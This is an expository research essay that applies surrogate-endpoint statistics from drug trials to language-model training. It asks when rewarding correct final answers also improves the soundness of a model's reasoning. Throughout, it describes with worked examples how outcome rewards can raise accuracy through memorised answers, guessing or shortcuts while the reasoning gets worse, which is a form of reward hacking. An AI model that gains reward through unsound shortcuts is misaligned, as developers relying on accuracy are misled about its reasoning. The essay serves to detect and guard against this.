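The odds that a correct answer rests on sound reasoning are p/(1 − p) × α/β. For a wrong answer they are p/(1 − p) × (1 − α)/(1 − β). If p changes while α and β stay fixed, both odds change by the same factor, unless the answer is a perfect sign of soundness (α = 1 and β = 0). An imperfect marker with fixed α and β therefore always fails Prentice's criterion when training improves the reasoning.

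Prentice considered using a later event as a surrogate for an earlier one that is hard to measure, and wrote that his criterion would again provide the link. He was right, because the weighted-average argument works whichever event comes first. But the criterion is sufficient, but not necessary. Buyse and Molenberghs call his conditions necessary and sufficient when both endpoints are binary. The example contradicts them, because accuracy changes exactly when soundness does, as the definition requires, even though the criterion fails.

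### A condition for a marker that comes after the outcome

A more suitable condition for final answers reverses the roles of S and T, requiring S to be independent of Z given T. Training must not change the chance of a correct answer among responses with sound reasoning or among those with unsound reasoning, so α and β must stay the same.

This condition is not one of Prentice's. It follows from the formula for accuracy, which can be rearranged as β + (α − β)p. Write p₀ for the share of sound reasoning before training and p₁ for the share after. If α and β are the same at both times, subtracting one accuracy from the other gives

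change in accuracy = (α − β) × (p₁ − p₀).

As long as α is larger than β, accuracy changes if and only if soundness changes, and in the same direction. This is more than the definition requires, and the formula also gives the size of the effect. In the example, dividing the 21-point rise in accuracy by 0.7, the gap between α and β, gives the true 30-point rise in soundness. This gap also determines how sensitive the surrogate is. If α were 0.9 and β were 0.8, the same improvement in reasoning would raise accuracy by only 3 points, which a developer could easily miss.

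The condition means that training affects answers only through the soundness of the reasoning. This is a strong assumption, because training can raise β and can also raise α by making the model less likely to miscopy the result of a sound derivation. Accuracy in the example would also have risen from 48% to 69% if p had stayed at 40% and β had risen from 0.2 to 0.55. To tell the two cases apart, someone has to read a sample of the reasoning from before and after training and estimate α and β from it.

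Such an audit can go wrong if it pools different types of problem. Suppose that half of the problems are multiple-choice, where unsound reasoning reaches the correct answer a quarter of the time, and half require a free answer, where it never does. At first the reasoning is sound on 40% of each type, so the overall β is 12.5%. Training then raises soundness to 80% on the free-answer problems and leaves it unchanged on the multiple-choice ones. Three quarters of the unsound responses are now on multiple-choice problems, so the overall β rises to almost 19%, although unsound reasoning has not become more successful on any problem.

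The remedy is to check the condition within each type of problem. Similarly, the version of Prentice's criterion in *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) compares people who had the same characteristics before treatment.

As with the original condition, no audit can prove that the reversed condition holds exactly, with no change at all in α and β. But a model can easily produce thousands of responses, so an audit can put narrow limits on the change. Measuring T is harder. If the person or program judging the reasoning tends to excuse bad steps when the answer is right, the estimate of β will be too low.

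### The proportion of the effect that the surrogate explains

A surrogate that narrowly fails Prentice's criterion may still be useful, so Freedman and colleagues suggested measuring how close it comes. Their measure compares the effect of treatment on T with the effect that remains after adjusting for S, in other words the effect among patients with the same value of S:

proportion explained = 1 − (adjusted effect / unadjusted effect)

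If the surrogate captures the whole effect, the adjusted effect is zero and the proportion is 1. They suggested that the lower end of the proportion's 95% confidence interval should be above 0.5, or perhaps 0.75.

They tried the method on a trial of cholestyramine, a cholesterol-lowering drug, in 3,806 middle-aged men with high cholesterol. Over an average of 7.4 years, about 6.9% of the men on the drug had a heart attack or died of heart disease, compared with 8.8% on placebo. The drug's effect, measured as a log odds ratio, was −0.261. Adjusting for each man's cholesterol after one year halved it to −0.131, so cholesterol appeared to explain about half of the benefit. But the 95% confidence interval for that proportion ran from 7% to 591%.

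An interval that wide is useless, as Freedman and colleagues acknowledged, and they showed that its width was not just bad luck. Even if a surrogate explains all of a treatment's effect, that effect must be about four times its standard error for a trial to have a good chance of showing that the surrogate explains at least half of it. With an effect eight times its standard error, a trial would have only a 73% chance of showing that the surrogate explains at least three quarters, even in the most favourable case Freedman and colleagues tabulated. Buyse and Molenberghs note that effects this strong are rare in trials.

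The proportion explained would mislead even with enough model responses to estimate it precisely. In the training example, the unadjusted effect on soundness is 30 percentage points. The share of responses with sound reasoning rises by 16.3 points among correct answers and by 14.9 among wrong ones. Pooling the responses from before and after training gives 117 correct answers and 83 wrong ones, and weighting the two rises by these numbers gives an adjusted effect of 15.7 points. The proportion explained is therefore 1 − 15.7/30, or about 0.48. Accuracy captures all of training's effect on the reasoning in this example, but a reader used to drug trials would conclude from this figure that it captures only about half.

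The error comes from misinterpreting the adjusted effect. In a drug trial, an effect that remains among patients with the same cholesterol suggests that the drug also acts by some other route. In the training example, an effect remains because correct answers can come from sound or unsound reasoning, and training changes the proportions. Freedman and colleagues came close to this point when they listed reasons why cholesterol might explain only part of the benefit. A man's cholesterol varies from day to day, so a single reading is a noisy measure of his usual level, and adjusting for that reading leaves part of the effect even if cholesterol accounts for the whole benefit. A final answer is likewise a noisy measure of whether the reasoning is sound.

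The result also depends on the scale. On the log-odds scale that Freedman and colleagues used, training multiplies the odds of sound reasoning by 3.5 overall, and by the same factor among correct answers and among wrong answers. Adjusting for correctness therefore leaves the effect unchanged, and the proportion explained is zero. They recognised that the choice of scale was somewhat arbitrary and gave a case in which it moved the proportion from 0.5 to 0.73. For a stable downstream marker, it can move the proportion from 0.48 to zero.

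The wrong training run can also score well on this measure. Suppose a second run also raises accuracy to 69% but keeps the sound share of correct answers at 75% and that of wrong answers at 8%. Prentice's criterion holds and the proportion explained is 1, a perfect result. However, soundness has risen only to 54%, and β has risen from 0.2 to 0.38, so unsound reasoning now reaches the correct answer almost twice as often, which makes this the more worrying run under the reversed condition.

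Buyse and Molenberghs proposed replacing the proportion explained with two other numbers, which suit final answers better. The first is the relative effect, the effect of treatment on T divided by its effect on S. In the example, these effects are 30 and 21 percentage points, so the relative effect is about 1.43. The second is the association between S and T within each treatment group. The odds of a correct answer are 36 times as high with sound reasoning as with unsound reasoning, both before and after training, as expected if α and β have not changed. The relative effect is useful for prediction only if it stays the same in the next trial, and a single trial cannot show that. Statisticians therefore turned to trial-level surrogacy, which needs many trials.

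### Principal stratification

Prentice's criterion has another flaw, which more data would not fix. It compares treated and untreated patients who have the same value of S, but treatment may already have changed S. Take two men with the same cholesterol reading, one of whom is on a cholesterol-lowering drug. Without the drug, his cholesterol would probably be higher, so the two men are different sorts of patients. Gilbert and Hudgens, in *Evaluating Causal Effect Predictiveness of Candidate Surrogate Endpoints*, explain that the comparison mixes the effect of the treatment with pre-existing differences between the patients.

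Training on answers creates the same problem. Before training, a model's correct answers may come mostly from easy questions, and after training they may include many harder ones. That change could lower the share of correct answers that rest on sound reasoning, even if the reasoning has not become worse on any question.

Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin proposed a solution in 2002. They grouped patients by the two values the surrogate would take in each patient, with and without the treatment, and called these groups principal strata. Treatment cannot move a patient between strata, because the stratum already describes the response to both options, so comparing treated and untreated patients within a stratum fairly measures the treatment's effect. For a good surrogate, the treatment should have no effect on T in the strata where it has no effect on S. Gilbert and Hudgens call this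 causal necessity. They add causal sufficiency, which means that the treatment must change T where it changes S by more than some amount.

Researchers cannot observe both values for the same patient, because once a patient takes the drug, they cannot see what would have happened without it. *Hard, harder, hardest* (Wolfson and Henn, 2014) ranks medical problems by how well researchers can work around this. HIV vaccine trials are among the easier ones. People on placebo have no immune response specific to HIV, so researchers know everyone's value without the vaccine. To estimate how the placebo group would have responded to the vaccine, they can vaccinate its uninfected members at the end of the trial and measure their response. They can also give everyone a rabies vaccine at the start to see whose immune system reacts strongly. Trials of heart drugs are among the hardest, because the blood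 markers vary in both groups and scientists often do not know why.

The most direct solution is a crossover trial, in which each patient takes the drug and the placebo in turn. Wolfson and Henn give the example of a drug for explosive temper in young people. A crossover trial works only if the condition comes back and the first treatment has no lasting effect, so it can't be used when the outcome is death.

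Crossover designs suit language models better than they suit patients. A developer can keep a copy of the model from before training and put the same question to the original and the trained model. Answering a question does not change a model's weights, so nothing carries over. The developer can also train several copies with different rewards and compare each with the original. *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments* (Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues, 2026) points out that, in people, even infinitely many randomised trials would not reveal how a treatment's effect on one person's surrogate is related to its effect on the same person's outcome. For a model, one run of the question before training and one after are enough to observe both effects, provided that someone can judge the reasoning.

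Here is one way in which the responses in the training example could divide into strata, if each response is to a different question and both copies answer the same 100 questions:

| Answer before → after training | Questions | Sound before | Sound after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct → correct | 48 | 36 | 42 |
| Wrong → correct | 21 | 0 | 21 |
| Correct → wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong → wrong | 31 | 4 | 7 |
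| All | 100 | 40 | 70 |

On 79 questions, training did not change whether the answer was right, but the number of these with sound reasoning rose from 40 to 49. Causal necessity therefore fails, because a model can correct its reasoning on a question it was already getting right, or reason soundly and still get the final answer wrong. Principal stratification, like Prentice's criterion, is too strict for a marker that comes after the outcome.

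The table is still worth having because it shows where the reasoning improved. Of the 30 questions on which it became sound, 21 also went from a wrong answer to a correct one, but the improvement on the other nine did not show in the answers. The overall totals could not have revealed this, because they are equally compatible with a run in which the model learned to answer 30 questions and lost nine others. In that case, a developer would probably want to know about the nine it had lost.

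Because models normally sample their tokens at random, a single answer from each copy could put some questions in the wrong stratum. A developer can make both copies always output the most probable next token, so that each gives one fixed answer per question, though perhaps not a typical one. Alternatively, the developer can ask each question many times and use the model's success rate on it as S.

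Dawid and Didelez (2012) raise a similar but more general objection in *Imagine a Can Opener*. They argue that principal strata are meaningful only in rare cases of strong functional dependence, and may be inappropriate even then. If a patient's response to a drug is partly random, there may be no fact about how a patient who didn't take it would have responded. A model that always chooses the most probable token is one of the rare cases, because the question and the model's weights determine its answer.

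### Predicting the next run

The most serious objection to principal stratification, raised by Pearl (2011) in *Principal Stratification*, is that it defines a surrogate only by what happens within a study that measures both S and T. Researchers want a surrogate for later studies, in which they will measure only S and conditions may differ. If conditions were sure to stay the same, he argues, ordinary correlation would be enough. He adds that the test can accept variables that are useless under new conditions and reject ones that predict very well.

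Gilbert, Hudgens and Wolfson (2011), in *Commentary on "Principal Stratification -- a Goal or a Tool?" by Judea Pearl*, concede that their measure, which is limited to one vaccine trial, is not of ultimate scientific interest. They defend it as a way to choose which immune responses to measure in early trials and to help judge whether a surrogate will carry over to a new setting. That defence is reasonable for a modest tool, but Pearl's objection is hard to answer when the surrogate is used in training. An audit of one run shows how answers and reasoning changed together in that run, but developers often go on to train for longer or with a different reward, and either could change α and β.

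Athey and colleagues take a more practical approach to doubts about any single surrogate: they combine several and check them against known results. They tested whether early data from a job-training programme in California could have predicted its effects over nine years. A combination of measures from the first six quarters, including employment and earnings, came close to the effect estimated from the full data. They do not claim that this establishes what would work for other programmes. They propose a library of such checks, so that researchers studying a new programme can see which early measures worked for similar ones.

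Another criterion is whether a surrogate leads to good decisions. *Evaluating Surrogates in Individualized Treatment Rules* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) shows that a surrogate can correctly indicate who benefits and still be a bad guide to whom to treat. Suppose a treatment raises both the surrogate and the outcome by 2 in one half of a population, and raises the surrogate by 3 and the outcome by 1 in the other half. The surrogate correctly shows that everyone benefits. But if there is only enough treatment for half of the people, choosing by the surrogate means treating the half whose outcome improves less, which is worse than choosing at random.

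A developer choosing among several training runs is in a similar position. If α and β are the same in every run and α is larger than β, the run with the highest accuracy also has the soundest reasoning. Suppose instead that one run produces the 69% accuracy of the example, with sound reasoning in 70% of responses, while another reaches 74% accuracy because its β is 0.5, with sound reasoning in only 60%. Accuracy correctly indicates that both runs improve on the original model, but choosing between them by accuracy would select the one with worse reasoning.

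## How answer accuracy can rise while soundness falls

Both training runs in the last comparison improved on the original model, and accuracy only ranked them in the wrong order. Accuracy can also rise while the reasoning becomes worse than before training. This is the surrogate paradox. *Criteria for surrogate end points* (Chen, Geng and Jia, 2007) was the first paper to define it, and showed that it can happen even with surrogates that satisfy several formal criteria, including one based on principal strata.

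Their definition of the surrogate paradox requires the surrogate to affect the true endpoint, but a final answer cannot affect the reasoning that came before it. Training on answers can therefore produce the paradox only in a looser sense, where better values of the surrogate are correlated with better outcomes but need not cause them, as with high HDL cholesterol before torcetrapib.

### Three sources of the paradox

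In 2013 the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele traced the surrogate paradox to direct effects of the treatment, confounding, and effects that differ between individuals. All three have counterparts in model training.

A direct effect of the drugs probably explains the deaths from encainide and flecainide. In training, the direct effect is on the answer, as when a model memorises answers and becomes more accurate without reasoning any better.

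Confounding means that something else influences both the surrogate and the true endpoint, as patients' general health probably did in the Normal Hematocrit Trial. In a test, the difficulty of the questions can do the same. Suppose, as an extreme case, that half of the questions are easy and half are hard, and that on any given question sound reasoning makes a correct answer no more likely. The model reasons soundly on 90% of its attempts at easy questions and answers correctly on 90%, while on hard questions both figures are 10%. Over the whole test, 82% of sound responses are correct but only 18% of unsound ones are, because most sound responses are to easy questions and most unsound ones are to hard questions. An auditor who pooled the questions would find an α of 0.82 and a β of 0.18 and conclude that accuracy was a good surrogate, even though training could ruin the model's reasoning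 without changing its accuracy.

Differences between individuals can produce the paradox even without confounding or a direct effect. Suppose a drug improves the surrogate in 40 of 100 patients, worsens it in 30 and leaves it unchanged in the rest. Suppose also that the 30 who get worse values need a good value to survive, and that the surrogate doesn't affect survival in the other 70. On average, the drug improves the surrogate and a better surrogate improves survival, but the drug kills 30 people.

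Accuracy can also rise while soundness falls when a test mixes different types of question. Suppose that half of the questions need a free answer, which unsound reasoning never gets right, and half are true-or-false, which unsound reasoning gets right half the time. Sound reasoning leads to a correct answer 90% of the time on both. Training then raises soundness by 20 percentage points on the free-answer questions and lowers it by 30 on the true-or-false ones. Accuracy rises by 18 points on the free-answer questions and falls by 12 on the others. Overall, accuracy rises by 3 points and soundness falls by 5, although α and β have not changed for either type. A developer would notice the fall in accuracy on the true-or-false questions only by looking at the two types separately.

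### The accuracy identity

Let the subscripts 0 and 1 mark values before and after training. Accuracy is p₀α₀ + (1 − p₀)β₀ before training and p₁α₁ + (1 − p₁)β₁ after it. Now consider a halfway point with the new p but the old α and β, where accuracy is p₁α₀ + (1 − p₁)β₀. Adding the change up to that point and the change from there on gives

change in accuracy = (α₀ − β₀)(p₁ − p₀) + p₁(α₁ − α₀) + (1 − p₁)(β₁ − β₀).

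Accuracy depends on how often the reasoning is sound, how often sound reasoning reaches the correct answer, and how often unsound reasoning does. If soundness falls, accuracy can still rise, provided that changes in the other two rates raise it by more than the fall in soundness lowers it.

Here is a training run in which that happens:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Share of responses with sound reasoning (p) | 40% | 35% |
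| Chance of a correct answer if sound (α) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Chance of a correct answer if unsound (β) | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Accuracy | 48% | 70.5% |
| Sound share of correct answers | 75% | 45% |
| Sound share of wrong answers | 8% | 12% |

The fall in soundness lowers accuracy by 0.7 × 0.05, or 3.5 points. The change in α contributes nothing, and the rise in β adds 0.65 × 0.4, or 26 points, so accuracy rises by 22.5 points. In both models, correct answers are much more likely than wrong ones to rest on sound reasoning. But training has made the reasoning worse, and the reasoning behind a correct answer is now unsound more than half of the time.

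The size of each contribution depends partly on the choice of halfway point. With the old p and the new α and β, the fall in soundness would lower accuracy by 1.5 points and the change in β would raise it by 24. The total is the same, and the rise comes from β either way.

β does not have to triple to hide a fall in soundness. In this example, a rise from 0.2 to about 0.25 would keep accuracy at 48%, and any further rise would increase it. If the share of sound reasoning had halved, from 40% to 20%, a β of 0.375 would have been enough to hide the loss. A higher α can have the same effect, but here it has little room to rise. Even if every sound response had ended in a correct answer, accuracy would only have returned to 48%.

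### What raises β

A model can memorise the answers to questions that it sees repeatedly in training or that appeared in its earlier training text. On those questions, β can approach 1 whatever reasoning the model writes. Memorised answers do not help with new questions, so a developer can check for memorisation without reading the reasoning, by comparing accuracy on old and new questions of similar difficulty.

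Guessing matters most when a question has few answer options, and training can make guesses more successful if the model learns to recognise implausible options. Asking the same questions without the options removes most of this advantage.

Shortcuts can be hard to detect. Suppose a problem asks for the smallest value of x² + y² when x + y = 10. A model that assumes without justification that x and y are equal gets 50, which is correct. If the problem instead asks for the largest value when neither number is negative, the same assumption still gives 50, but the correct answer is 100. Outcome rewards can reinforce the assumption if most of the training problems have symmetrical solutions. New problems from the same source may not expose it, because it works on most of them too.

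### Conditions that exclude the paradox

Statisticians have found several sets of conditions that rule out the paradox. Hughes, Thiébaut and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers*, give a compact set of three:

- Association: in each treatment group, better values of S go with better values of T.
- Stochastic ordering: whatever threshold one picks for S, at least as large a share of treated as of untreated patients exceed it.
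- No harmful residual effect: among patients with the same value of S, treated patients do at least as well as untreated ones.

For a surrogate with two values, two steps show why these are enough. First, we move patients in the untreated group from the worse value of S to the better one until the proportions match the treated group's. Good outcomes are more common at the better value, so their overall rate cannot fall. We then replace the untreated group's rate of good outcomes at each value of S with the treated group's. Those rates are at least as high, so the overall rate again cannot fall.

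Ma, Yin and colleagues (2017), in *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox*, describe a slightly weaker version that Wu and colleagues had published in 2011, in which the association has to hold in only one of the two groups. For a training run, the conditions become:

| Condition | What to measure | Labels of soundness needed | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic ordering | Accuracy before and after training | None, only an answer key | Holds: 48% and 70.5% |
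| Association | Sound share of correct answers and of wrong answers | A sample from at least one model | Holds: 75% against 8% before, 45% against 12% after |
| No harmful residual effect | The same two shares, compared before and after training | Samples from both models | Fails: 75% falls to 45% among correct answers |

If a program gives partial credit, stochastic ordering requires that the share of responses scoring above each possible mark does not fall, which a higher average mark does not guarantee.

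A harmful residual effect does not prove that soundness fell, because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In the run that reached 74% accuracy with a β of 0.5, soundness rose from 40% to 60% even though the share of correct answers with sound reasoning fell from 75% to 73%.

*Causal Effect Estimation Under Uncertain Statistical Surrogacy* (2026) describes a study that used CD4 counts at week 20 as a surrogate, and a test for any treatment effect the surrogate missed. After adjustment for the surrogate and patients' other characteristics, treatment still had an average effect of about 37 CD4 cells (p-value 0.006). Assuming this remaining effect was zero made the estimate of the overall treatment effect look much more precise, but also changed it markedly. A developer could make a similar mistake by assuming that correct answers are equally good evidence of sound reasoning before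 and after training, and more test questions would only make the wrong estimate look more certain.

*Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (Yin et al., 2016) derives conditions that researchers can test using only observed data. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (Liu, Jiang et al., 2026) describes these conditions as sufficient and almost necessary. But the conditions address a paradox in which the surrogate has a causal effect on the true endpoint, so they do not carry over directly to final answers.

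The formula for accuracy supplies a test that does suit final answers. If α₁ is larger than β₁, soundness has risen if and only if

accuracy after training > p₀α₁ + (1 − p₀)β₁.

The right-hand side is the accuracy the trained model would have if its reasoning were sound as often as before. In the example, this is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.6, or 72%. The model reached only 70.5%, so soundness must have fallen. With the same α, an accuracy of 70.5% would have meant that soundness rose only if β was below 0.575.

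Estimating p₀ for the test requires labelled responses from the original model. For the trained model, a cautious developer can set α₁ to 1, its highest possible value, and then needs only an upper limit on β₁. In the example, an upper limit of 0.5 on β would be enough to rule out a fall in soundness. Finding this limit usually requires labelling a sample of the trained model's responses and checking how often the unsound ones end in a correct answer.

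### Predicting the paradox in a new run

A developer who has labelled responses from before and after a run can compare the two values of p directly, so they no longer need conditions to rule out the paradox. Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025), in *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*, make the same point about drug trials. Researchers can check the conditions only in a study that measured the true endpoint, but they need the conditions to hold in a later study that measures only the surrogate. The earlier check applies to the later study only if the relation between S and T stays the same, which Hsiao and colleagues consider unlikely.

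They ask instead how far that relation could change before the paradox became likely. They estimate the relation in the earlier study, separately for treated and untreated patients, and generate hundreds of random variations on it. Applying each variation to the surrogate values in the new study gives one possible effect on the true endpoint. The resilience probability is the share of these effects that are harmful, so a low value is reassuring despite the name.

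Hsiao and colleagues tried the method on two HIV trials that compared three drugs with two, using the change in CD4 count as a surrogate for the change in the amount of virus. This resembles training on answers more closely than most medical examples do, because the surrogate is an effect of the true endpoint. Only 1.4% of the variations were harmful. But the researchers had to choose how much the relation could vary, and the share would have been above 10% with a wider range that they also considered.

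A similar calculation for final answers shows how much the result depends on that choice. Suppose an audit of an earlier run found an α of 0.9 and a β of 0.2. A new run starts from a model whose reasoning is sound 40% of the time and reaches 70.5% accuracy, but nobody has labelled the new responses. If α is still 0.9 and β is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6, there is a 6% chance that soundness fell. If that range extends to 0.7, the chance is 25%.

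In *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience*, Hsiao and Parast (2026) estimate the amount of variation from several earlier studies instead of choosing it. They tested this on data from a comparison of two schizophrenia drugs, treating each psychiatrist's patients as a separate study, for 28 studies in all. The surrogate was a short symptom scale and the true endpoint was a longer one. They set aside two of the psychiatrists and predicted those two psychiatrists' results from the other 26. The estimated probability of harm was 0.15 for the psychiatrist whose patients showed the paradox and 0.02 for the one whose patients did not.

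The order is right, but the standard errors were 0.345 and 0.308, so the difference could easily be due to chance. A risk of 15% also might not have stopped anyone from relying on the surrogate. The method did better in simulations with ten studies of 100 patients per group, as long as it allowed for curved relations between S and T. In one case where the true risk was 8%, a version that assumed straight-line relations estimated it at 84%.

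A developer can do the equivalent by labeling samples from several past runs and checking how much α and β varied. The new run then needs no labels, but the estimate is reliable only if training changes β in similar ways again. A new shortcut could raise β well above its values in the earlier runs.

### Harm to individual patients and questions

A treatment can also help people on average and still harm some of them. Ma and colleagues give the example of warfarin, which prevents strokes in people with a common heart rhythm disorder but can cause fatal bleeding. They also constructed a case in which the treatment never worsens anyone's surrogate and a better surrogate never harms anyone. In this case, the treatment raises the rate of good outcomes by 3 percentage points, yet 23.5% of people do worse with it than without it. The case satisfies Prentice's criterion, so meeting the criterion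 does not rule out such harm.

Researchers running a drug trial normally cannot count the people a treatment harms, because they observe each person under only one treatment. Liu and colleagues therefore consider many ways a patient's results with and without treatment could be related, and score the surrogate by the worst of them. If the data are consistent with S and T moving in opposite directions, the score shrinks towards zero. A developer can avoid much of this uncertainty by comparing the original and trained models on the same questions.

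## What theorems say about training on correct answers

The conditions above concern the results of a training run. Other researchers start from the learning rule and prove which kinds of reasoning it makes more common. If the rule always favored sound reasoning over unsound reasoning, a developer could rely on an answer key without reading the model's reasoning.

### Why rewarding answers can favour sound reasoning

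The most direct theorem, from Wen and colleagues, concerns a single training question and makes two assumptions. The more important one, which they call logical coherence, is that sound reasoning reaches the correct answer more often than unsound reasoning does (α > β). The other is that GRPO samples a large group of responses to the question, including both right and wrong answers, so that the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards are close to their expected values.

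The proof is short. The expected reward is α for a sound response and β for an unsound one, and the group average is pα + (1 − p)β. Subtracting the average from each and dividing by the standard deviation, σ, gives the expected advantages:

- sound responses: (1 − p)(α − β) / σ
- unsound responses: −p(α − β) / σ

If α is larger than β, sound responses have a positive advantage and unsound responses have a negative one. On average, training therefore makes sound reasoning more likely, even though the grading program checks only the final answer.

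With the earlier values of 0.9 for α, 0.2 for β and 40% for p, the expected advantage is +0.84 for sound responses and −0.56 for unsound ones. A sound response that ends in a wrong answer scores −0.96, but nine out of ten sound responses end in a correct answer and score +1.04.

This is a strong argument for outcome rewards, which need no step labels and no judge that a model could learn to fool. The argument holds even if the gap between α and β is small and sound reasoning is rare at the start, as long as it sometimes occurs. The main assumption is also plausible for most free-response questions, because a valid derivation leads to the right number, while an invalid one could lead to many wrong numbers.

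Training reinforces a sound response most strongly when sound responses are rare. In the ideal case, where α is 1 and β is 0, a sound response has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p), where p is the share of responses that are sound. The advantage is 3 when a tenth of responses are sound and a third when nine tenths are. Wen and colleagues expect the gap between α and β to widen during training, which would speed up learning. In their runs, the share of correct answers that came from sound reasoning rose slowly.

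However, the proof works equally well for any other trait that correlates with correct answers. Wen and colleagues make this point by replacing "sound" and "unsound" with "long" and "short". If long responses are correct more often, training favours length. They use this to explain why DeepSeek's model wrote longer responses as training went on.

Wen and colleagues conclude that p rises monotonically, but the inequality covers only one update, because α and β describe the current model and every update can change them. They expect the gap between α and β to widen, but the theorem does not prove this. They acknowledge that a model may start out with biases that happen to produce right answers, and that training would then reinforce incorrect reasoning. They also limit the theorem to the training questions and do not claim that it guarantees sound reasoning on new ones.

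### When a shortcut is more reliable than sound reasoning

β is an average over every kind of unsound reasoning, and training can change the mixture. Suppose that a model answers one question with three kinds of chain of thought. Sound chains make up 30% of its responses and are correct 80% of the time. A shortcut makes up 5% and is correct 95% of the time. The other 65% are muddled attempts that are correct 5% of the time.

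A simple model of training multiplies each chain's initial share by exp(reward × t), where the reward is the chain's success rate and t is the amount of training, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives updates of this form for training with a penalty on how far the probabilities move at each step. It uses GRPO's advantages instead of raw success rates, but the shares follow the same path. Subtracting the group average changes every share by the same factor, which the rescaling removes, and dividing by the standard deviation σ only changes how fast the shares move along the path.

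| | t = 0 | t = 5 | t = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound chains | 30% | 71% | 23% |
| Shortcut | 5% | 25% | 77% |
| Other chains | 65% | 4% | 0% |
| Accuracy | 32% | 81% | 92% |
| β, averaged over all unsound chains | 0.11 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Sound share of correct answers | 75% | 70% | 20% |

Early in training, almost all of the gain comes from replacing muddled attempts, and sound reasoning benefits most because it starts out much more common than the shortcut. Once few muddled attempts remain, the shortcut grows mostly by replacing sound reasoning. Accuracy rises throughout, so a developer who watched only accuracy would choose the model at t = 20, whose reasoning is less sound than the original model's.

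A kind of chain gains share exactly when its success rate is above the model's current accuracy. Sound chains therefore spread until accuracy reaches 80%, at about t = 4.6, and then decline. β overtakes α at the same time. So Wen and colleagues' inequality is correct throughout this example, but its assumption stops being true partway through the run.

Sound reasoning dominates in the long run only if it remains the most reliable route to reward. Being more reliable than unsound reasoning on average is not enough, because training can raise the average for unsound reasoning by favoring the best shortcut. If the shortcut in the example succeeded only 70% of the time, 98% of chains would be sound at t = 20, with an accuracy of 80%. The more reliable shortcut in the original example produces higher accuracy but much worse reasoning.

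Making a shortcut rarer delays its success less than one might expect. In the example, the shortcut becomes as common as sound reasoning at about t = 12. If it started a thousand times rarer, it would reach that point at about t = 58. In practice, though, a chain that rare might never be sampled.

Training on correct answers can favour a shortcut over sound reasoning. α should be close to 1 when every step is valid and nothing is missing, but training strengthens general ways of working, and even a careful one sometimes fails. A long derivation gives a model more chances to make a mistake, miscopy its result or run out of room before the answer. The answer key may also be wrong. A memorised answer avoids most of these risks. Yu and colleagues describe a similar case in matrix-manipulation tasks, where accuracy can rise through shortcuts that bypass step-by-step work, while the written chains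 often shrink to outlines or partial restatements of the task.

A penalty for moving away from the original model can stop this process early. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) gives the best policy under such a penalty, which weights each original probability by exp(reward / penalty strength). If the penalty applies to the shares of the three kinds of chain, t is 1 divided by the penalty strength. A strength of 0.2 holds the model at t = 5, with 71% of its chains sound, and a strength of 0.05 lets it reach t = 20. Accuracy is 11 points lower under the stronger penalty, so a developer looking only at accuracy would have no reason to choose it.

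### The answer as a diagnostic test

If a correct final answer is treated as a diagnostic test for sound reasoning, α in Wen and colleagues' proof is the test's true-positive rate and β is its false-positive rate. Statisticians call the difference, α − β, Youden's index, J. It is 1 for a perfect test, 0 for a test no better than chance, and negative for one that does worse than chance.

Rad and colleagues used the same index to study checker error. They divide a model's solutions into good and bad ones, and suppose that a faulty checker accepts good solutions at one rate and bad solutions at another. With one kind of good solution and one kind of bad, the share p of good solutions under GRPO changes at the rate

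η × (J / σ) × p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate. Everything except J is positive as long as p is between 0 and 1, so the sign of J alone determines the direction. If J is positive, good solutions take over completely. If J is zero, there is no systematic change, and if J is negative, bad solutions take over. Rad and colleagues call this a phase transition, because moving J from just above zero to just below it reverses the final result. The size of J affects only the speed, or in their phrase, "rate, not fate".

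They tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python problems. They flipped correct marks at random to produce the error rates they wanted, and averaged five runs per setting. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on its first attempt.

| J | Bad solutions accepted | Good solutions rejected | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
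| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

The results agree with the prediction about the sign of J. They are weaker evidence on whether noise affects only the speed of learning, because the runs ended after two passes through the data, when accuracy still differed between settings. Rad and colleagues leave open what accuracy longer runs would have reached.

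In the two settings with J = 0.3, the model learned more with a strict checker that rejected good solutions than with a lenient one that accepted bad ones. The formula explains why. It predicts that learning begins more than twice as fast with the strict checker, because σ starts at about 0.19 with that checker and 0.44 with the lenient one. Similarly, when training rewards correct final answers, a model would initially learn soundness faster from problems that sound reasoning solves only 30% of the time and unsound reasoning never solves than from problems that sound reasoning always solves and unsound reasoning solves 70% of the time.

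The mathematics also applies to soundness, with "good" meaning sound and "accepted" meaning correct, if all sound chains have the same success rate α and all unsound chains have the same success rate β. Soundness then rises if α > β and falls if α < β.

The promise about the final result does not carry over so easily to shortcuts. The checker errors in the experiment were random, so no type of bad program was more likely to be accepted than another, and the model had no pattern to exploit. A shortcut is a systematic false positive, which a model can learn to produce consistently. In the example with three kinds of chain, J starts at 0.69, which looks very healthy, but ends at −0.15. Rad and colleagues allow for error rates that drift, but their equation then gives only the current direction, and they held the rates fixed in their experiments. A developer would therefore need to estimate α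 and β repeatedly during a run.

Two other results apply to sound reasoning. First, a kind of solution that the model never produces at the start of training stays absent, so training on answers cannot reinforce sound reasoning unless the model already produces some. Second, when several kinds of solution earn the same reward, GRPO without a penalty tends to concentrate on whichever was most common at the start. If a shortcut and a sound method are equally reliable, the model may therefore come to favor the one it used more often before training.

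### Making unsound reasoning fail more often

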